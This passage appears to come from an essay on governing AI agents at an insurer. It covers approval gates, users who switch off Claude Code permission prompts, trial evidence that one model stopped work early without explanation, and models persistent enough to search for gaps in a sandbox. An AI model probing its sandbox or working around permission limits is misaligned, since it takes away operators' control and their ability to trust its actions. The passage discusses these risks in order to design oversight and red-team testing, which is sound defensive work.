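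Commercial pressure is harder to answer. A manager who has promised savings by the end of the quarter will look for reasons to count three errors in 124 answers as two. Users also push for wider permission. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off approval prompts or set the program to stop prompting them about commands, and the share who had written their own standing approvals was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users widened the agent's permission without passing any gate. Anthropic responded by having auto mode ignore standing approvals broad enough to let any code run.

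HERA's trial offers a partial remedy. Gomez and colleagues wrote down in advance how they would compare the agent's conclusion with the expert's, kept the expert's answer sealed, and committed to publishing every session so that they could not select a favourable one. The insurer could likewise have its internal auditors hold the reference answers and count the errors. To withdraw permission, it can adopt the kind of rule the six agencies recommend, which automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the second error in 30 checked answers switches the assistant to analyst review without a meeting, a manager who disagrees has to argue for restoring the permission and cannot just delay its removal.

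A determined executive can still change the gate. These rules require whoever changes it to do so openly, with a name and a date on the decision, and a written rule inside a company can't do much more than that.

A new model raises a different problem, because the insurer collected its evidence with the old one. In HERA's sessions, two models measured the same device with the same instructions and reference material. Claude Fable 5 worked for 13 to 14 hours. Claude Opus 5 stopped after five and a half hours, before completing the suggested measurements, and gave no reason. It reached the right conclusion but with less confidence. If Gomez and colleagues had relied on Fable 5 alone, they would have misjudged how thoroughly Opus 5 would work.

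When the model changes, the insurer can keep using its reference answers, planted faults and return conditions. As long as the provider keeps the old model available, it can continue to serve staff while the insurer runs the new one in shadow. The insurer then loses only the improvement that the new model might bring during that time. If it instead took the new model out of direct use for the six weeks needed to repeat both query gates in full, two model changes a year would make it lose almost a quarter of its time at stage four.

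But a stored set of questions tests only for failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so their good behaviour there was no evidence of how a model that would spend an hour looking for a gap would behave. A more persistent model can therefore make the fixed limits less reliable, as well as the measured error rate. Before the insurer gives a new model the old one's permissions, it should have someone try to get past the read-only account, the row limit and the list of eleven addresses, and then let a few people use the model, closely monitored, for the first weeks.
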